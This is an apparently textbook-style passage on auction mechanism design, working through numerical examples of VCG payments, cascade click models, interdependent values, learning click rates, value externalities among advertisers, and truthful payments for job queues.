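With truthful reports, ad 2 goes first, because 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 is more than 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. Ad 1's advertiser gains 1.8 and pays nothing, because ad 2 would be worth 1 with or without ad 1. If ad 1's advertiser instead claims that c = 1, the auctioneer calculates a total of 2 + 1 = 3 with ad 1 on top and chooses that order. The auctioneer again charges nothing, because the claim implies that every reader goes on to ad 2. Ad 1's advertiser now gains 2, while welfare falls from 2.8 to 2.2 and ad 2 loses 80 percent of its readers.

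The proof for VCG fails at the term O(a), the others' welfare. With public click rates, O(a) depends only on the others' reports. Here it also depends on ad 1's reported c, so the advertiser can increase its credit for the others' welfare by reporting a better c.

Economists call values interdependent when one bidder's private information affects what an outcome is worth to another. Here, the slot below ad 1 is worth 0.2 or 1 to ad 2's advertiser, depending on a number that only ad 1's advertiser knows. Private job lengths also make values interdependent in queues.

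### What no payments on reports can do

No other payment formula based on reports can solve this problem if the auctioneer always wants the best page. Suppose ad 2's report is truthful and fixed.

1. If two reports by ad 1's advertiser led to the same page at different prices, it would always choose the cheaper one. So there is one price for the top slot and one for the lower slot.
2. Suppose ad 1 is worth 2 per look. The best page has it in the lower slot if c = 0.2 and in the top slot if c = 0.9. The advertiser's own clicks in each slot do not depend on its c, so it will report whichever c gets it the better deal. It reports truthfully in both cases only if the two deals are equally good, which means that the top slot must cost 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 more.
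3. Suppose ad 1 is worth 4 per look. The best page again has it in the lower slot if c = 0.2 and in the top slot if c = 0.9. Now the top slot must cost 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 more.

The difference in price cannot be both 0.2 and 0.4.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved a much more general result in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. They require only that truthful reporting be best on average, given what a bidder believes about the others. Even so, an auction can always choose the best outcome only if a bidder's private numbers affect its own preferences in the same proportions as they affect what is best for everyone. When bidders have several private numbers and values are interdependent, this condition holds only in exceptional cases. It fails in the cascade because c affects which page is best but not the advertiser's own preferences between slots.

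Settling for less than the best outcome generally doesn't restore truthfulness either, as Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame (2006) show in *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation*. They study ex post equilibrium, in which truthful reporting is each bidder's best choice whatever the others' private information is, as long as the others report truthfully. With several private numbers per bidder, interdependent values and no lotteries, the only rules that make truthful reporting an ex post equilibrium for typical valuations choose the same outcome whatever the bidders report. The cascade is not a typical case, because an auctioneer can always show a single ad and charge a second price, which is truthful even if every c is private but loses all the clicks from the other slots.

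### Payments that wait for the clicks

Both theorems assume that payments depend only on reports. Mezzetti's *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2004) avoids them by splitting the mechanism into two stages. Bidders first report their private information, and the auctioneer chooses an outcome. After seeing what the outcome is worth to them, bidders report that value, and the auctioneer uses these second reports to calculate payments, crediting each bidder with what the others actually gained.

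A weakness of this method is that a bidder's second report affects only the others' payments, which leaves the bidder indifferent between lying and telling the truth. An ad auctioneer does not need the second report, because it can count the clicks itself and multiply them by the reported values per click. Computer scientists call such payments execution-contingent, since they depend on what happens after the auctioneer has chosen the page.

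In the two-ad example, ad 1's advertiser now pays 1 minus the value of the clicks that ad 2 actually gets, where 1 is the others' best welfare without that advertiser.

| Ad 1's reported c | Ad on top | Ad 1's clicks are worth | Gain with payments from reports | Gain with payments from realised clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (true) | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

The advertiser now loses 0.6 by lying. It still wins the top slot, but only a fifth of the readers go on to ad 2, so it pays 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on average.

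This makes truthful reporting an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. An advertiser's payoff is the page's actual welfare, with the others' clicks counted at their reported values, minus an amount it cannot influence. It therefore does best when the auctioneer chooses the page with the highest actual welfare. The auctioneer is sure to choose that page only if the others have also reported their continuation probabilities truthfully.

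Suppose ad 2's advertiser claims that its c is 0.1 instead of 0.9. If ad 1's advertiser reports truthfully, the auctioneer puts ad 1 on top, because it believes that few readers would get past ad 2. Ad 1's advertiser then gains 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If it understates its value so that ad 2 goes first, 90 percent of ad 2's readers still go on to ad 1, so it gets 1.8 and pays nothing. Its best reply to the lie is therefore to lie as well. Ad 2's advertiser has no reason to lie if ad 1's advertiser is truthful, because doing so reduces its own gain from 0.8 to 0.2.

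Lies about values per click do not have this effect because, as in ordinary VCG, the auctioneer credits ad 1's advertiser with ad 2's reported value whether or not it is true.

Execution-contingent payments can also let the auctioneer do without knowing the position factors in a separable model. Ranking ads by p × v doesn't require the factors, so the auctioneer would otherwise need them only to compute payments. In *Truthful Learning Mechanisms*, an advertiser pays the generalized second-price charge when a user clicks its ad, and receives a rebate whenever a user clicks an ad lower on the page. The rebate is the lower ad's reported value per click minus that ad's own second-price charge.

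For example, suppose three ads compete for two slots.

| Ad | Value per click, v | Standalone click rate, p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ad 1 goes first and ad 2 second. Ad 1's advertiser pays 2 per click on its own ad and receives 0.5 for each click on ad 2. If the lower slot has a position factor of 0.6, the advertiser pays 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, which is the VCG payment. The auctioneer doesn't need to know the position factor, because the advertiser is credited for each actual click on ad 2.

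The payments are right only on average over the clicks. If ad 2's advertiser knew that both ads would get a click, it would report 3 instead of 1. Its ad would move to the top, and the advertiser would pay 2 for the click on its own ad and receive a rebate of 3 for the click on ad 1. It would gain 2 instead of 0.5.

Although advertisers cannot normally predict clicks, they can fake them. In this example, an advertiser could collect 3 each time it had a program click on the ad below its own. Advertisers cannot manipulate the auctioneer's random draws in this way, so the paper considers truthfulness in expectation over clicks weaker than truthfulness in expectation over those draws. The auctioneer can also lose money on individual searches, because the rebates may exceed the charges.

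### Learning click rates while selling ads

An auctioneer that estimates click rates from its own auctions has to decide how often to show ads whose rates it does not yet know. Researchers measure the loss from learning by regret, the total welfare or revenue lost over T searches compared with VCG using the true click rates. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per search falls towards zero.

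The same advertisers bid in many searches, so truthfulness now has to hold across the whole sequence. An advertiser might bid high today to keep a rival off the page, so that the auctioneer never corrects an estimate of the rival's click rate that is too low by chance. If bids influenced which clicks the auctioneer observed, the auctioneer would also lack data it needs to compute the payments.

The solution is to collect click data before bids affect the outcome. *Truthful Learning Mechanisms* describes such an auction for cascade users whose continuation probabilities and position factors are already known.

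1. For a fixed number of searches, the auctioneer rotates the ads through the slots in an order that does not depend on the bids. It charges nothing.
2. It counts each ad's clicks, corrects for the share of readers who reached the ad, and so estimates p. It then adds a safety margin to each estimate.
3. In all later searches it runs VCG with these estimates, charges per click, and never updates them.

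*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, a 2026 paper on a buyer who repeatedly chooses among producers, uses the same argument for dominance. During exploration, bids affect neither the outcome nor the data. The later auctions are truthful for whatever fixed estimates the data produce, so truthful bidding is dominant over the whole sequence. For ads, the estimates are fixed weights on the bids, so the auctions in step 3 are affine maximisers.

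Exploration has to be free for advertisers, because a charge based on bids would make some false bids profitable, and a charge independent of bids could exceed an ad's value, so advertisers might stay out.

### What dominance costs

If the auctioneer uses τ of its T searches for exploration, the errors in its estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√τ, so the total loss is roughly τ + T/√τ. The loss is smallest, at about T^(2/3), when τ is also about T^(2/3). For a million searches, ignoring constant factors, that means about 10,000 exploratory searches and estimates that are off by about 1 percent.

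The constant factors in the paper's guarantee make it uninformative at a million searches. With ten ads, three slots and a lowest position factor of 0.8, the paper's formula for a separable model makes about 41,000 of those searches free, and the guarantee limits lost revenue per search to 0.49 times the highest possible value per click. Click rates in the paper's simulations are between 1 and 10 percent, so a page with three ads is worth at most 0.3 times that value. At a billion searches, the limit falls to about 0.054 times that value. The simulations confirm that regret (the lost revenue) grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of searches, but they also show that the bound overstates how fast regret grows with the number of slots.

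For cascade users, the bound grows at the same rate with T but faster with the number of slots, because estimation errors add up down the page when the auctioneer calculates payments.

For single-slot auctions, earlier work found that dominant-strategy truthfulness requires separate exploration and a welfare regret of at least T^(2/3), while truthfulness in expectation allows exploration to continue throughout and lowers the regret to about √T. For a million searches, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, again ignoring constant factors. The payments come from the single-run method, so they vary widely from one search to the next.

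*Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) also achieves revenue regret of order √T when advertisers consider only the current search. If their values stay the same over time, its auction can earn more than a second-price auction with known click rates. However, advertisers that plan ahead have more ways to influence what the auctioneer learns.

The table shows how regret grows in *Truthful Learning Mechanisms* and the earlier results it lists.

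| What the auctioneer has to learn | Dominant strategies | Truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Click rates, one slot | T^(2/3) | √T for welfare |
| Standalone click rates, several slots | T^(2/3) | open whether it can be lower |
| Position factors only | T | 0 over clicks, a constant over the auctioneer's draws |
| Standalone click rates and position factors | T | T^(2/3) |
| Continuation probabilities | T | open |

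With a regret of T, the loss per search never goes away, however long the auctioneer learns. This happens when the position factors are unknown, even though the auctioneer can rank the ads correctly without them. The payment for each step in an ad's click curve has to be exact, so even a small error in a position factor gives some advertiser a reason to lie. The rebate payments have no regret. They avoid the problem because users' clicks follow the true position factors.

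Continuous exploration is also harder with several slots. The paper describes attempts to extend the single-slot methods with √T regret, for example by keeping a separate estimate for every ad and slot, but none of the resulting methods was monotone.

Unknown continuation probabilities cause the same problem as in the three-ad example, where overestimating ad 1's c meant that ad 3 got fewer clicks when it bid more. For its loss per search to fall to zero, an auctioneer must eventually choose the page its estimates rank best, and the paper shows that this rule is not monotone. One rule that remains truthful assigns each ad to one slot in advance and holds a separate auction for each slot, but it loses welfare on every search. The single-run payment method doesn't help, because it also needs a monotone rule.

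The result applies to exact dominance. As the estimates of c improve, the published click rates and payments approach the true ones, and the most an advertiser can gain by lying shrinks towards zero. An auctioneer that accepts a small incentive to lie can therefore learn continuation probabilities from its own data and run VCG with them.

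## What if bidders care who else is shown?

An advertiser can also lose sales to a competitor on the same page without losing any clicks. This is a value externality, and the advertiser's private information is then a list of values, one for each arrangement.

VCG payments can keep truthful bidding dominant even when bidders care who else is shown. The proof still holds if V(a), the bidder's value for arrangement a as a whole, replaces v × r(a), and the payment is still H − O(a). Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) confirm in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* that VCG still maximises welfare in this setting. However, each bidder must know how much it loses when a rival is shown. If that loss depends on something only the rival knows, such as a planned discount, values are interdependent and truthful reporting is no longer dominant.

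### An example with two advertisers

Suppose advertiser X earns 10 per search if its ad appears alone and 4 if Y's ad appears too. Y earns 5 either way. (This example and the other calculations about X and Y are original.)

| Page | Value to X | Value to Y | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| X and Y | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Y alone | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The auctioneer shows X alone. Without X, Y would get 5, and now it gets nothing, so X pays 5 and keeps 5.

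X's report can change which page is shown, but not the price of any page. Given Y's report, X pays 5 for a page to itself and nothing for a page shared with Y. *DiffAuction* (2026) uses the same structure for ads inside generated images. Each advertiser reports a value for every possible configuration of the image, and the others' reports determine its prices.

- If X understates the harm from Y and claims that a shared page is worth 5.5, the auctioneer shows both ads. X pays nothing but gains only 4.
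- If X overstates the harm and claims that a shared page is worth 0, it still appears alone and still pays 5.

Overstating the harm can also leave a bidder worse off. Suppose a shared page is really worth 6 to X. A truthful report puts both ads on the page, for a welfare of 11. X pays nothing and gains 6, while Y pays 10 − 6 = 4 for the harm it does to X. If X claims that a shared page is worth only 4, it appears alone, pays 5 and gains only 5.

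When bidders care who else is shown, an auction that takes one bid from each advertiser and always fills the page can miss the best page. Ghosh and Sayedi show that the resulting loss in value has no upper limit. If every ad is worth 1 when shown alone and 0.01 when shown with others, a page of ten ads is worth at most 0.1, compared with 1 for a page with a single ad.

### Long reports

With ten advertisers and three slots, each ad can appear on 3 × 9 × 8 = 216 different full pages. An advertiser that cares about the exact arrangement has to report a value for each page. With 1,000 advertisers and ten slots, it has to report about 10²⁸ values. Ghosh and Sayedi doubt that advertisers, especially less sophisticated ones, could work out their values for a wide range of pages.

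Finding the best page can be hard even when bidders' reports are short. Suppose each ad is worth 1 unless one of a few named rivals appears, in which case it is worth 0. The best page is then the largest group of ads without a conflict. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate well.

### Staying out may not avoid the harm

In all the auctions so far, a bidder that stayed out had a payoff of zero. But a brand can lose a customer to a rival's ad even if its own ad is not on the page. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales in which the buyer can harm everyone else. Its main example is the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but feared that other countries would get them.

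Suppose an auctioneer can sell one slot to an entrant or to one of two established firms. The entrant gains 3 from the slot, and each established firm loses 2 if the entrant gets it. The established firms gain nothing from the slot itself.

Giving the slot to the entrant would produce a total value of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so VCG leaves it empty. Without one of the established firms, the entrant and the other established firm would together gain 3 − 2 = 1 from giving the entrant the slot. Each established firm therefore pays 1 and ends up with −1, even though its ad does not appear. Staying out would be worse, because the entrant would win and the firm would lose 2.

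This holds in general if the auctioneer runs the same auction without the absent bidder.

1. Let a′ be the arrangement the auctioneer would choose without the bidder. The others' welfare in a′ is H.
2. The arrangement a that it chooses with the bidder has the highest total welfare, so V(a) + O(a) is at least V(a′) + H.
3. A truthful bidder ends up with V(a) + O(a) − H, which is at least V(a′), its value if it stays out.

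VCG is therefore individually rational, but V(a′) may be negative. If the auctioneer promised to leave the slot empty whenever an established firm stayed out of the auction, both firms would stay out and avoid paying the 1. An auctioneer that charges only for clicks could not collect these payments anyway.

A seller can raise revenue by choosing what happens if a buyer stays out. Jehiel and colleagues show that a seller that knows all the values and harms should threaten to sell to whichever rival that buyer fears most. In the example, the seller can threaten each established firm with a sale to the entrant and charge each just under 2. It then earns nearly 4, compared with 2 under VCG, without selling to the entrant. Ukraine likewise received American aid and Russian debt relief for giving up its missiles. The threat works only if the buyers believe the seller would carry it out.

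In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (1999), Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti assume that buyers privately know how much each possible winner would harm them. The seller then needs to check only that one critical type of each buyer will take part, because if it does, all the other types will too. If every sale harms the losers, the critical type is the one that gains least from winning and suffers least when others win.

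The paper also shows why a single bid is not enough in a second-price auction. In a symmetric market, buyers bid their value plus the average harm they expect if they lose. For example, a buyer that gains 6 from winning and loses 2 if one rival wins or 4 if another does bids 6 + 3 = 9. If the less harmful rival bids 8.5, the buyer wins and gets 6 − 8.5 = −2.5, but it would have lost only 2 by letting that rival win. The buyer's best bid depends on which rival would otherwise win, so it has no dominant strategy.

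Jehiel and Moldovanu add that firms may deliberately stay out of a second-price auction. If an entrant would gain 3 from winning and harm each of two established firms by 4, either firm would pay 3 to keep it out, but each would rather the other did. There is no equilibrium in which both are certain to take part. Under VCG neither firm pays, because the other firm's loss alone outweighs the entrant's gain.

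### Monotonicity with many values

When a bidder reports one number, a rule has truthful payments if a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. When a bidder reports a value for each page, one report can be higher for some pages and lower for others, so neither may be the higher bid. The condition that replaces the one above compares pages in pairs. With the others' reports fixed, let P(a) be the price of page a. Suppose the bidder gets page a if its values are V and page b if they are W.

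1. A bidder with values V must not prefer b, so V(a) − P(a) is at least V(b) − P(b).
2. A bidder with values W must not prefer a, so W(b) − P(b) is at least W(a) − P(a).
3. Adding the two cancels the prices and leaves W(b) − W(a) ≥ V(b) − V(a).

Weak monotonicity requires that if a change in a bidder's report moves the auctioneer from page a to page b, the reported advantage of b over a has not fallen. When V(a) is v × r(a), this reduces to the condition for clicks. In the example, X gets the page to itself when it reports that this is worth at least 5 more than sharing, so reporting a larger advantage never makes X share the page.

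Weak monotonicity is necessary for truthful payments, but it is not always sufficient. Suppose a bidder can have only three possible lists of values.

| Bidder's values | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page the rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| W | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Every pair of lists satisfies weak monotonicity. For example, page 2 is worth 2 more than page 1 under V, and only 1 more under U. But under each list, the next page is worth 1 more than the page the rule chooses. No prices can stop the bidder from lying, because page 2 would have to cost at least 1 more than page 1, page 3 at least 1 more than page 2, and page 1 at least 1 more than page 3.

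Cyclic monotonicity rules out such loops. When any number of possible lists are arranged in a circle, their total value for their own pages must be at least as large as their total value when each is matched with the next list's page. Here the totals are 6 and 9, so the condition fails. If the condition holds for every circle, the price limits never contradict one another and truthful payments exist.

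*Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) reports that a simpler test, weak monotonicity, is sufficient when there are finitely many pages and the possible lists form a convex set, meaning that any average of two possible lists is also possible. This result doesn't cover the bidder in the table, who has only three possible lists and no averages between them.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti's 1999 paper gives a similar condition for auctions with lotteries, where truthful reporting is best on average given a buyer's beliefs about the others. The area formula now has to work along a path from one list of values to another. An auctioneer could calculate the payment by raising the value for page 1 first and then page 2, or the reverse. Both orders must give the same payment, which monotonicity alone does not guarantee.

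### Roberts' theorem

The conditions are much more restrictive if a bidder can have any value for any page. Roberts proved in 1979 that every truthful rule must then be an affine maximiser, which chooses the page with the highest weighted welfare plus a fixed bonus for that page. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses no lotteries and that there are at least three pages, each of which the rule chooses for some reports (*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, 2018). *Implementation and Aggregation in Restricted Domains* corrects the theorem for ties, which the rule may have to break with further affine maximisers.

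An auctioneer that cannot compute the best page can therefore fix a smaller set of pages in advance and choose the best of them exactly, but it cannot use a greedy method and then find payments that make it truthful. The theorem also excludes rules like the bucket auction for AI-generated text, which is monotone but does not maximise anything.

Advertisers' values are somewhat restricted, though. For instance, an advertiser may get nothing from any page without its ad, or may not care about the order of its competitors. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, simplify the proof in the hope of extending the theorem to restricted settings such as auctions for packages of items.

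Other truthful rules can exist in such settings. Suppose X may buy the whole page for 5 or one slot for 1, and Y may buy a slot for 2 if one is free. The auctioneer picks the option that is best for X, given whether Y would buy. With the values in the example, X buys the whole page and gains 5, because it would gain only 4 − 1 = 3 from a shared page. The rule is truthful if Y cares only about whether its own ad appears.

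This rule is not an affine maximiser. X would keep the page even if Y's value were 1,000, so an affine maximiser would have to give Y's value zero weight, and the value could then never affect the outcome. But it does here, because X would buy one slot instead and appear alone if Y's value were below 2. The auctioneer can compute this rule easily, but it may lose almost all the welfare.

### One bid and public harm

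Several ad auctions keep reports short by limiting what bidders can say. Ghosh and Mahdian ask each bidder for one number, its value for winning a customer, and assume that the auctioneer knows how the ads affect each other. In one of their models, a public factor between 0 and 1 for each ordered pair of firms gives the fraction of the first firm's value that remains when the second is also shown. If the factor for Y's effect on X is 0.4, X reports only its value of 10, and the auctioneer calculates that sharing a page with Y is worth 4 to X. The ordinary monotonicity condition then applies, but finding the best page is still as hard as the independent set problem.

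Ghosh and Mahdian apply their main model, the rational-choice model, to websites that sell a customer's contact details to several firms, such as mortgage lenders. The model assumes the auctioneer knows how common each ranking of the firms is among customers. Even approximating the best set of firms is hard in general, but they found a fast truthful auction with a guarantee that depends on how widely the firms' values differ.

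1. The auctioneer picks a threshold at random from a list such as 1, 2.72 and 7.39, where each is e (about 2.72) times the one before.
2. It discards every firm whose bid is below the threshold.
3. It ignores the remaining bids and repeatedly adds the firm that would attract the most additional customers, until it reaches the limit on firms.

A bid affects only whether the firm passes the threshold, so the auctioneer can charge the firm the threshold price for each customer it wins. Truthful bidding is then dominant whichever threshold the auctioneer draws. If the highest possible value is ten times the lowest, the auction guarantees about 1/13 of the maximum welfare.

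The paper also has a version without randomness, which tries every threshold and keeps the one with the highest product of threshold and share of customers reached. Its proof shows that a firm that raises its bid stays chosen, but it may get fewer customers. Here is an original counterexample with room for two firms.

| Share of customers | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Firm 1 | none |
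| 30% | Firm 2 | Firm 1 |
| 45% | Firm 3 | none |
| 5% | Firm 3 | Firm 2 |

Firm 2 bids 4 and firm 3 bids 1.5. If firm 1 bids 2, the threshold of 1 selects firms 1 and 3, who reach everyone, for a score of 1. The threshold of 2.72 selects only firm 2, for a score of 2.72 × 0.35 = 0.95. The auctioneer chooses firms 1 and 3, and firm 1 wins 50 percent of the customers.

If firm 1 bids 3, it and firm 2 both pass the threshold of 2.72. Together they reach 55 percent of customers and score 1.50, so the auctioneer chooses them. Firm 1 now wins only 20 percent of customers, because those who like both firms prefer firm 2. No payments can make this version truthful, but the random version is unaffected.

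### A second bid for exclusivity

Ghosh and Sayedi let each advertiser submit two bids per click, one for appearing alone and one for appearing with others. The auctioneer compares the highest exclusive bid with the best full page, which takes very little computation to find because it only requires sorting the shared bids. VCG payments make truthful bidding dominant if advertisers care only about exclusivity. In the example, X bids 10 to appear alone and 4 to appear with others, Y bids 5 for each, and the result is the same as before.

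The guarantee fails if an advertiser is harmed more by some rivals than by others. Suppose there are two slots and a third advertiser, Z, that earns 3 whenever its ad appears. Z does not harm X, so a page with X and Z is worth 10 to X, while a page with X and Y is still worth 4, but X can report only one value for a shared page.

| X's shared bid | Page if Y takes part | X's gain | Page if Y stays out | X's gain |
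|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X alone | 10 − 8 = 2 | X alone | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 10 | X and Y | 4 − 3 = 1 | X and Z | 10 − 0 = 10 |

X's better bid depends on whether Y takes part, so X has no dominant strategy. With full reports, the auctioneer would show X and Z when all three take part, and X would pay 5 and gain 5.

Ghosh and Sayedi also design two auctions, GSP2D and NP2D, that resemble the generalized second-price auction so that advertisers would find them familiar, but neither is truthful. GSP2D charges ordinary second prices on full pages, while NP2D charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept both its slot and the page type. If a full page would maximize welfare but bidding leads to an exclusive ad, GSP2D achieves at least a third of the maximum welfare and NP2D at least half, provided the losers bid at least their true values.

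### Naming rivals

*On Expressing Value Externalities in Position Auctions* (Constantin, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes an auction in which advertisers can attach conditions to their bids. A shoe company can make its bid valid only if its ad appears above a competitor's, or only if the competitor does not appear at all. An ad is worth nothing to its advertiser if the page violates a condition. This extends *Bidding to the Top*, which let advertisers refuse any slot below a chosen position.

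Finding the best page under these conditions is NP-hard, so the auctioneer fills the slots greedily from the top. For each slot, it takes the highest bidder whose placement violates no condition, including those of the ads already placed. Each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot.

Truthful bidding is not dominant, since this is still a second-price auction with several slots. But Constantin and colleagues prove that, for any fixed bid no higher than the advertiser's value, reporting the conditions truthfully is dominant if they are downward-monotonic. Conditions are downward-monotonic when an advertiser that rejects a slot also rejects every lower slot, given where the other advertisers are placed.

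1. False conditions cannot move the advertiser up, because it was already eligible for the higher slots and others outbid it there.
2. They cannot move it down and keep it on the page either, because a downward-monotonic condition that excludes it from its slot also excludes it from every lower one.
3. If a truthful advertiser gets no slot, dropping a condition can only win it a slot that it does not want.

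The restriction is necessary. Suppose three advertisers value a click at 60, 40 and 10, and each slot gets 90 percent as many clicks as the one above. The first advertiser pays 40 a click for the top slot and gains 20. If it falsely refuses the top slot, it gets the second slot for 10 a click and gains 0.9 × 50 = 45.

The area formula does not make this greedy auction fully truthful. Suppose two advertisers have values of 30 and 20, and the first refuses to appear below the second. The first advertiser wins the top slot with or without this condition.

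- If it reports the condition, it gets no clicks with a bid below 20, so the formula charges it 20.
- If it hides the condition, it gets 0.9 clicks with a bid below 20, so the formula charges it only 20 × 0.1 = 2.

VCG charges 2 in both cases, because the second advertiser would get a value of 20 without the first and gets 18 when shown below it. When the first advertiser reports the condition, exact maximisation puts it on top as soon as its bid reaches 2, since the page is then worth 2 + 18 = 20. The greedy method would show the second advertiser alone until the first one's bid reached 20, and the formula charges for that mistake.

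The greedy method's welfare guarantee falls as more advertisers object to the same rival. With the same 90 percent decline between slots, the method achieves at least 53 percent of the best possible welfare if at most one advertiser objects to any given rival, and at least 29 percent if up to three do. Exact algorithms exist for special cases, such as when advertisers fall into a few categories and may only ask to appear above everyone else in their own category.

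X needs a more flexible condition, since a page with Y is still worth 4 to X. Constantin and colleagues consider bids that fall when the page violates a condition, but reporting the conditions truthfully is no longer dominant. In their example, four advertisers bid 100, 70, 50 and 30 for three almost equal slots, and each bid halves if a condition fails. The second advertiser has no real conditions, so if it reports truthfully, it pays 50 and gains 20. If it falsely claims that it must appear above the first, its bid drops to 35, and it gets the third slot for 30 and gains 40.

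## Do the same payments work for queues?

Suppose several agents queue for a machine that handles one job at a time and finishes each job it starts. Each agent has its own job length, t hours, and its own waiting cost, w per hour. It waits for every job ahead of its own, so it cares who is ahead. The planner knows every job's length, but only the agent knows its w.

Because the job lengths are public, the planner can calculate how long each agent would wait in any order. Each agent's private information is therefore a single number, as in the slot auction, but it is multiplied by hours lost instead of clicks gained. The dominance proof for VCG payments applies unchanged, provided the planner finds the exact order with the lowest total waiting cost.

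### The cheapest order

Suppose i and j are neighbours in the queue. If i goes first, j waits tᵢ hours for it, at a cost of wⱼtᵢ. If j goes first, i's wait costs wᵢtⱼ. The two jobs together take equally long either way, so the swap makes no difference to anyone else. Agent i should therefore go first if wᵢtⱼ is at least wⱼtᵢ, which means that the planner should sort the jobs in decreasing order of

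w / t.

De and Mitra (2015), in *Incentives and justice for sequencing problems*, credit this rule to a 1956 paper by W. Smith. It resembles the score for cascade users, except that it uses the hours a job delays those behind it instead of the readers an ad drives away. The planner can find the best order with a single sort, so it never needs an approximation.

Here is an example with three agents. (The numerical examples in this section are original.)

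| Agent | Length, t | Waiting cost per hour, w | w / t | Hours waited | Waiting cost | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 × (6 + 2) = 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Waiting costs 12 in total. The next best order, 1, 3, 2, would cost 14, and the worst, 3, 2, 1, would cost 24.

### The payment

An agent's pivot payment is the others' waiting cost with the agent in the queue, minus their lowest possible waiting cost without it. If the agent leaves, those ahead of it wait just as long, and those behind it each wait t hours less, where t is the length of the agent's job. The payment is therefore t times the sum of the hourly waiting costs of everyone behind the agent. De and Mitra trace this formula to a 1978 paper by R. J. Dolan.

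Agent 2 cannot gain by misreporting its w when the others report 6 and 2.

| Agent 2's report | Place | Waiting cost | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Last | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 to 12 | Second | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Above 12 | First | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Agent 2 pays 4 to pass agent 3, which saves an hour, and 12 to pass agent 1, which saves another hour. These prices equal the reports at which agent 2 moves up, as the area formula requires.

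The payment formula works because the remaining agents keep their order when one leaves. An agent's w / t does not depend on who else is in the queue, so those behind the gap move up. In the running example, by contrast, there were fewer slots than ads, so when the auctioneer removed B or D, A came onto the page and each payment needed a new search for the best page. In a cascade without position factors and with a slot for every ad, removing an ad would not reorder the others either.

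Serving everyone can leave an agent worse off than if it had stayed away. Agent 2 bears a total cost of 10, so it loses 1 if its job is worth only 9 to it. The planner could make VCG individually rational again by also asking what each job is worth and turning some away. But then one agent's departure could let in an agent that the planner had rejected, and the simple formula would no longer hold.

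### Returning the money

The three agents pay 12 in total. A search engine keeps such payments as revenue, but colleagues who share a machine may want the money back. The planner can give each agent a rebate without affecting incentives if it depends only on the others' reports. In many settings, such rebates cannot add up to exactly what the agents pay for every set of reports. Suijs (1996), in *On incentive compatibility and budget balancedness in public decision making*, proved that they can for queues in which each agent's cost is proportional to time.

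The total payment is a sum over pairs of agents, where each pair's term is the length of the job in front times the hourly cost of the agent behind. Which of the two is in front depends only on their own numbers, so a third agent can receive a share of the term but cannot influence it. With n agents, the planner splits each pair's term equally among the n − 2 agents outside the pair. Each agent then receives the total that the others would pay in a queue without it, divided by n − 2. De and Mitra use the same construction for a different order.

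| Agent | Payment | Rebate | Waiting cost | Total cost | Average cost in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

With two agents there is no outsider, and no rebates can return exactly what was collected. Suppose both jobs take an hour and each w is either 1 or 2. The agent in front pays the lower of the two costs, which is 1 if both costs are 1, 2 if both are 2, and 1 in each of the two mixed cases. The rebates would therefore have to add up to 3 over the two cases with equal costs and to 2 over the two mixed cases. But each agent's rebate depends only on the other's report, so both sums contain the same four rebates and must be equal.

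Balanced payments can leave an agent worse off than a random order would. In the example, agent 2 waits one hour, the same as its average in a random order, but also makes a net payment of 2, so it loses even though the total cost falls by a third. If all three jobs took an hour, nobody would lose, because the agents' total costs would be 6, 6 and −2, compared with 6, 6 and 2 in a random order. Suijs also proved that no balanced and truthful scheme for his class of problems can satisfy a particular condition on individual rights.

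Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2023), in *Balanced VCG mechanisms for sequencing problems*, describe all the efficient, truthful and balanced schemes. They find that the natural extension of a scheme for equal jobs no longer treats equals equally when job lengths differ. If agents with the same hourly cost count as equals, the table shows the same problem, because agents 1 and 2 both have w = 6 but one bears 4 and the other 8.

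Mitra and Mutuswami (2006) also point out that balance is usually hard to achieve with several machines, that groups of agents can manipulate the schemes, and that some equilibria are inefficient. In the example, if agent 3 reports a cost of zero, its own place and net receipt stay the same, but agent 2 pays 2 less at agent 1's expense. An inefficient equilibrium arises if agent 2 reports 100, agent 1 reports 2.5 and agent 3 is truthful. The order is then 2, 1, 3, with a waiting cost of 18.

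- Agent 2 pays 9 for first place, and second place would cost it 10.
- Agent 1 bears 14, but would have to pay 102 to go first and would lose 18 by going last.
- Agent 3 could save a waiting cost of 2 by passing agent 1, but would have to pay 2.5.

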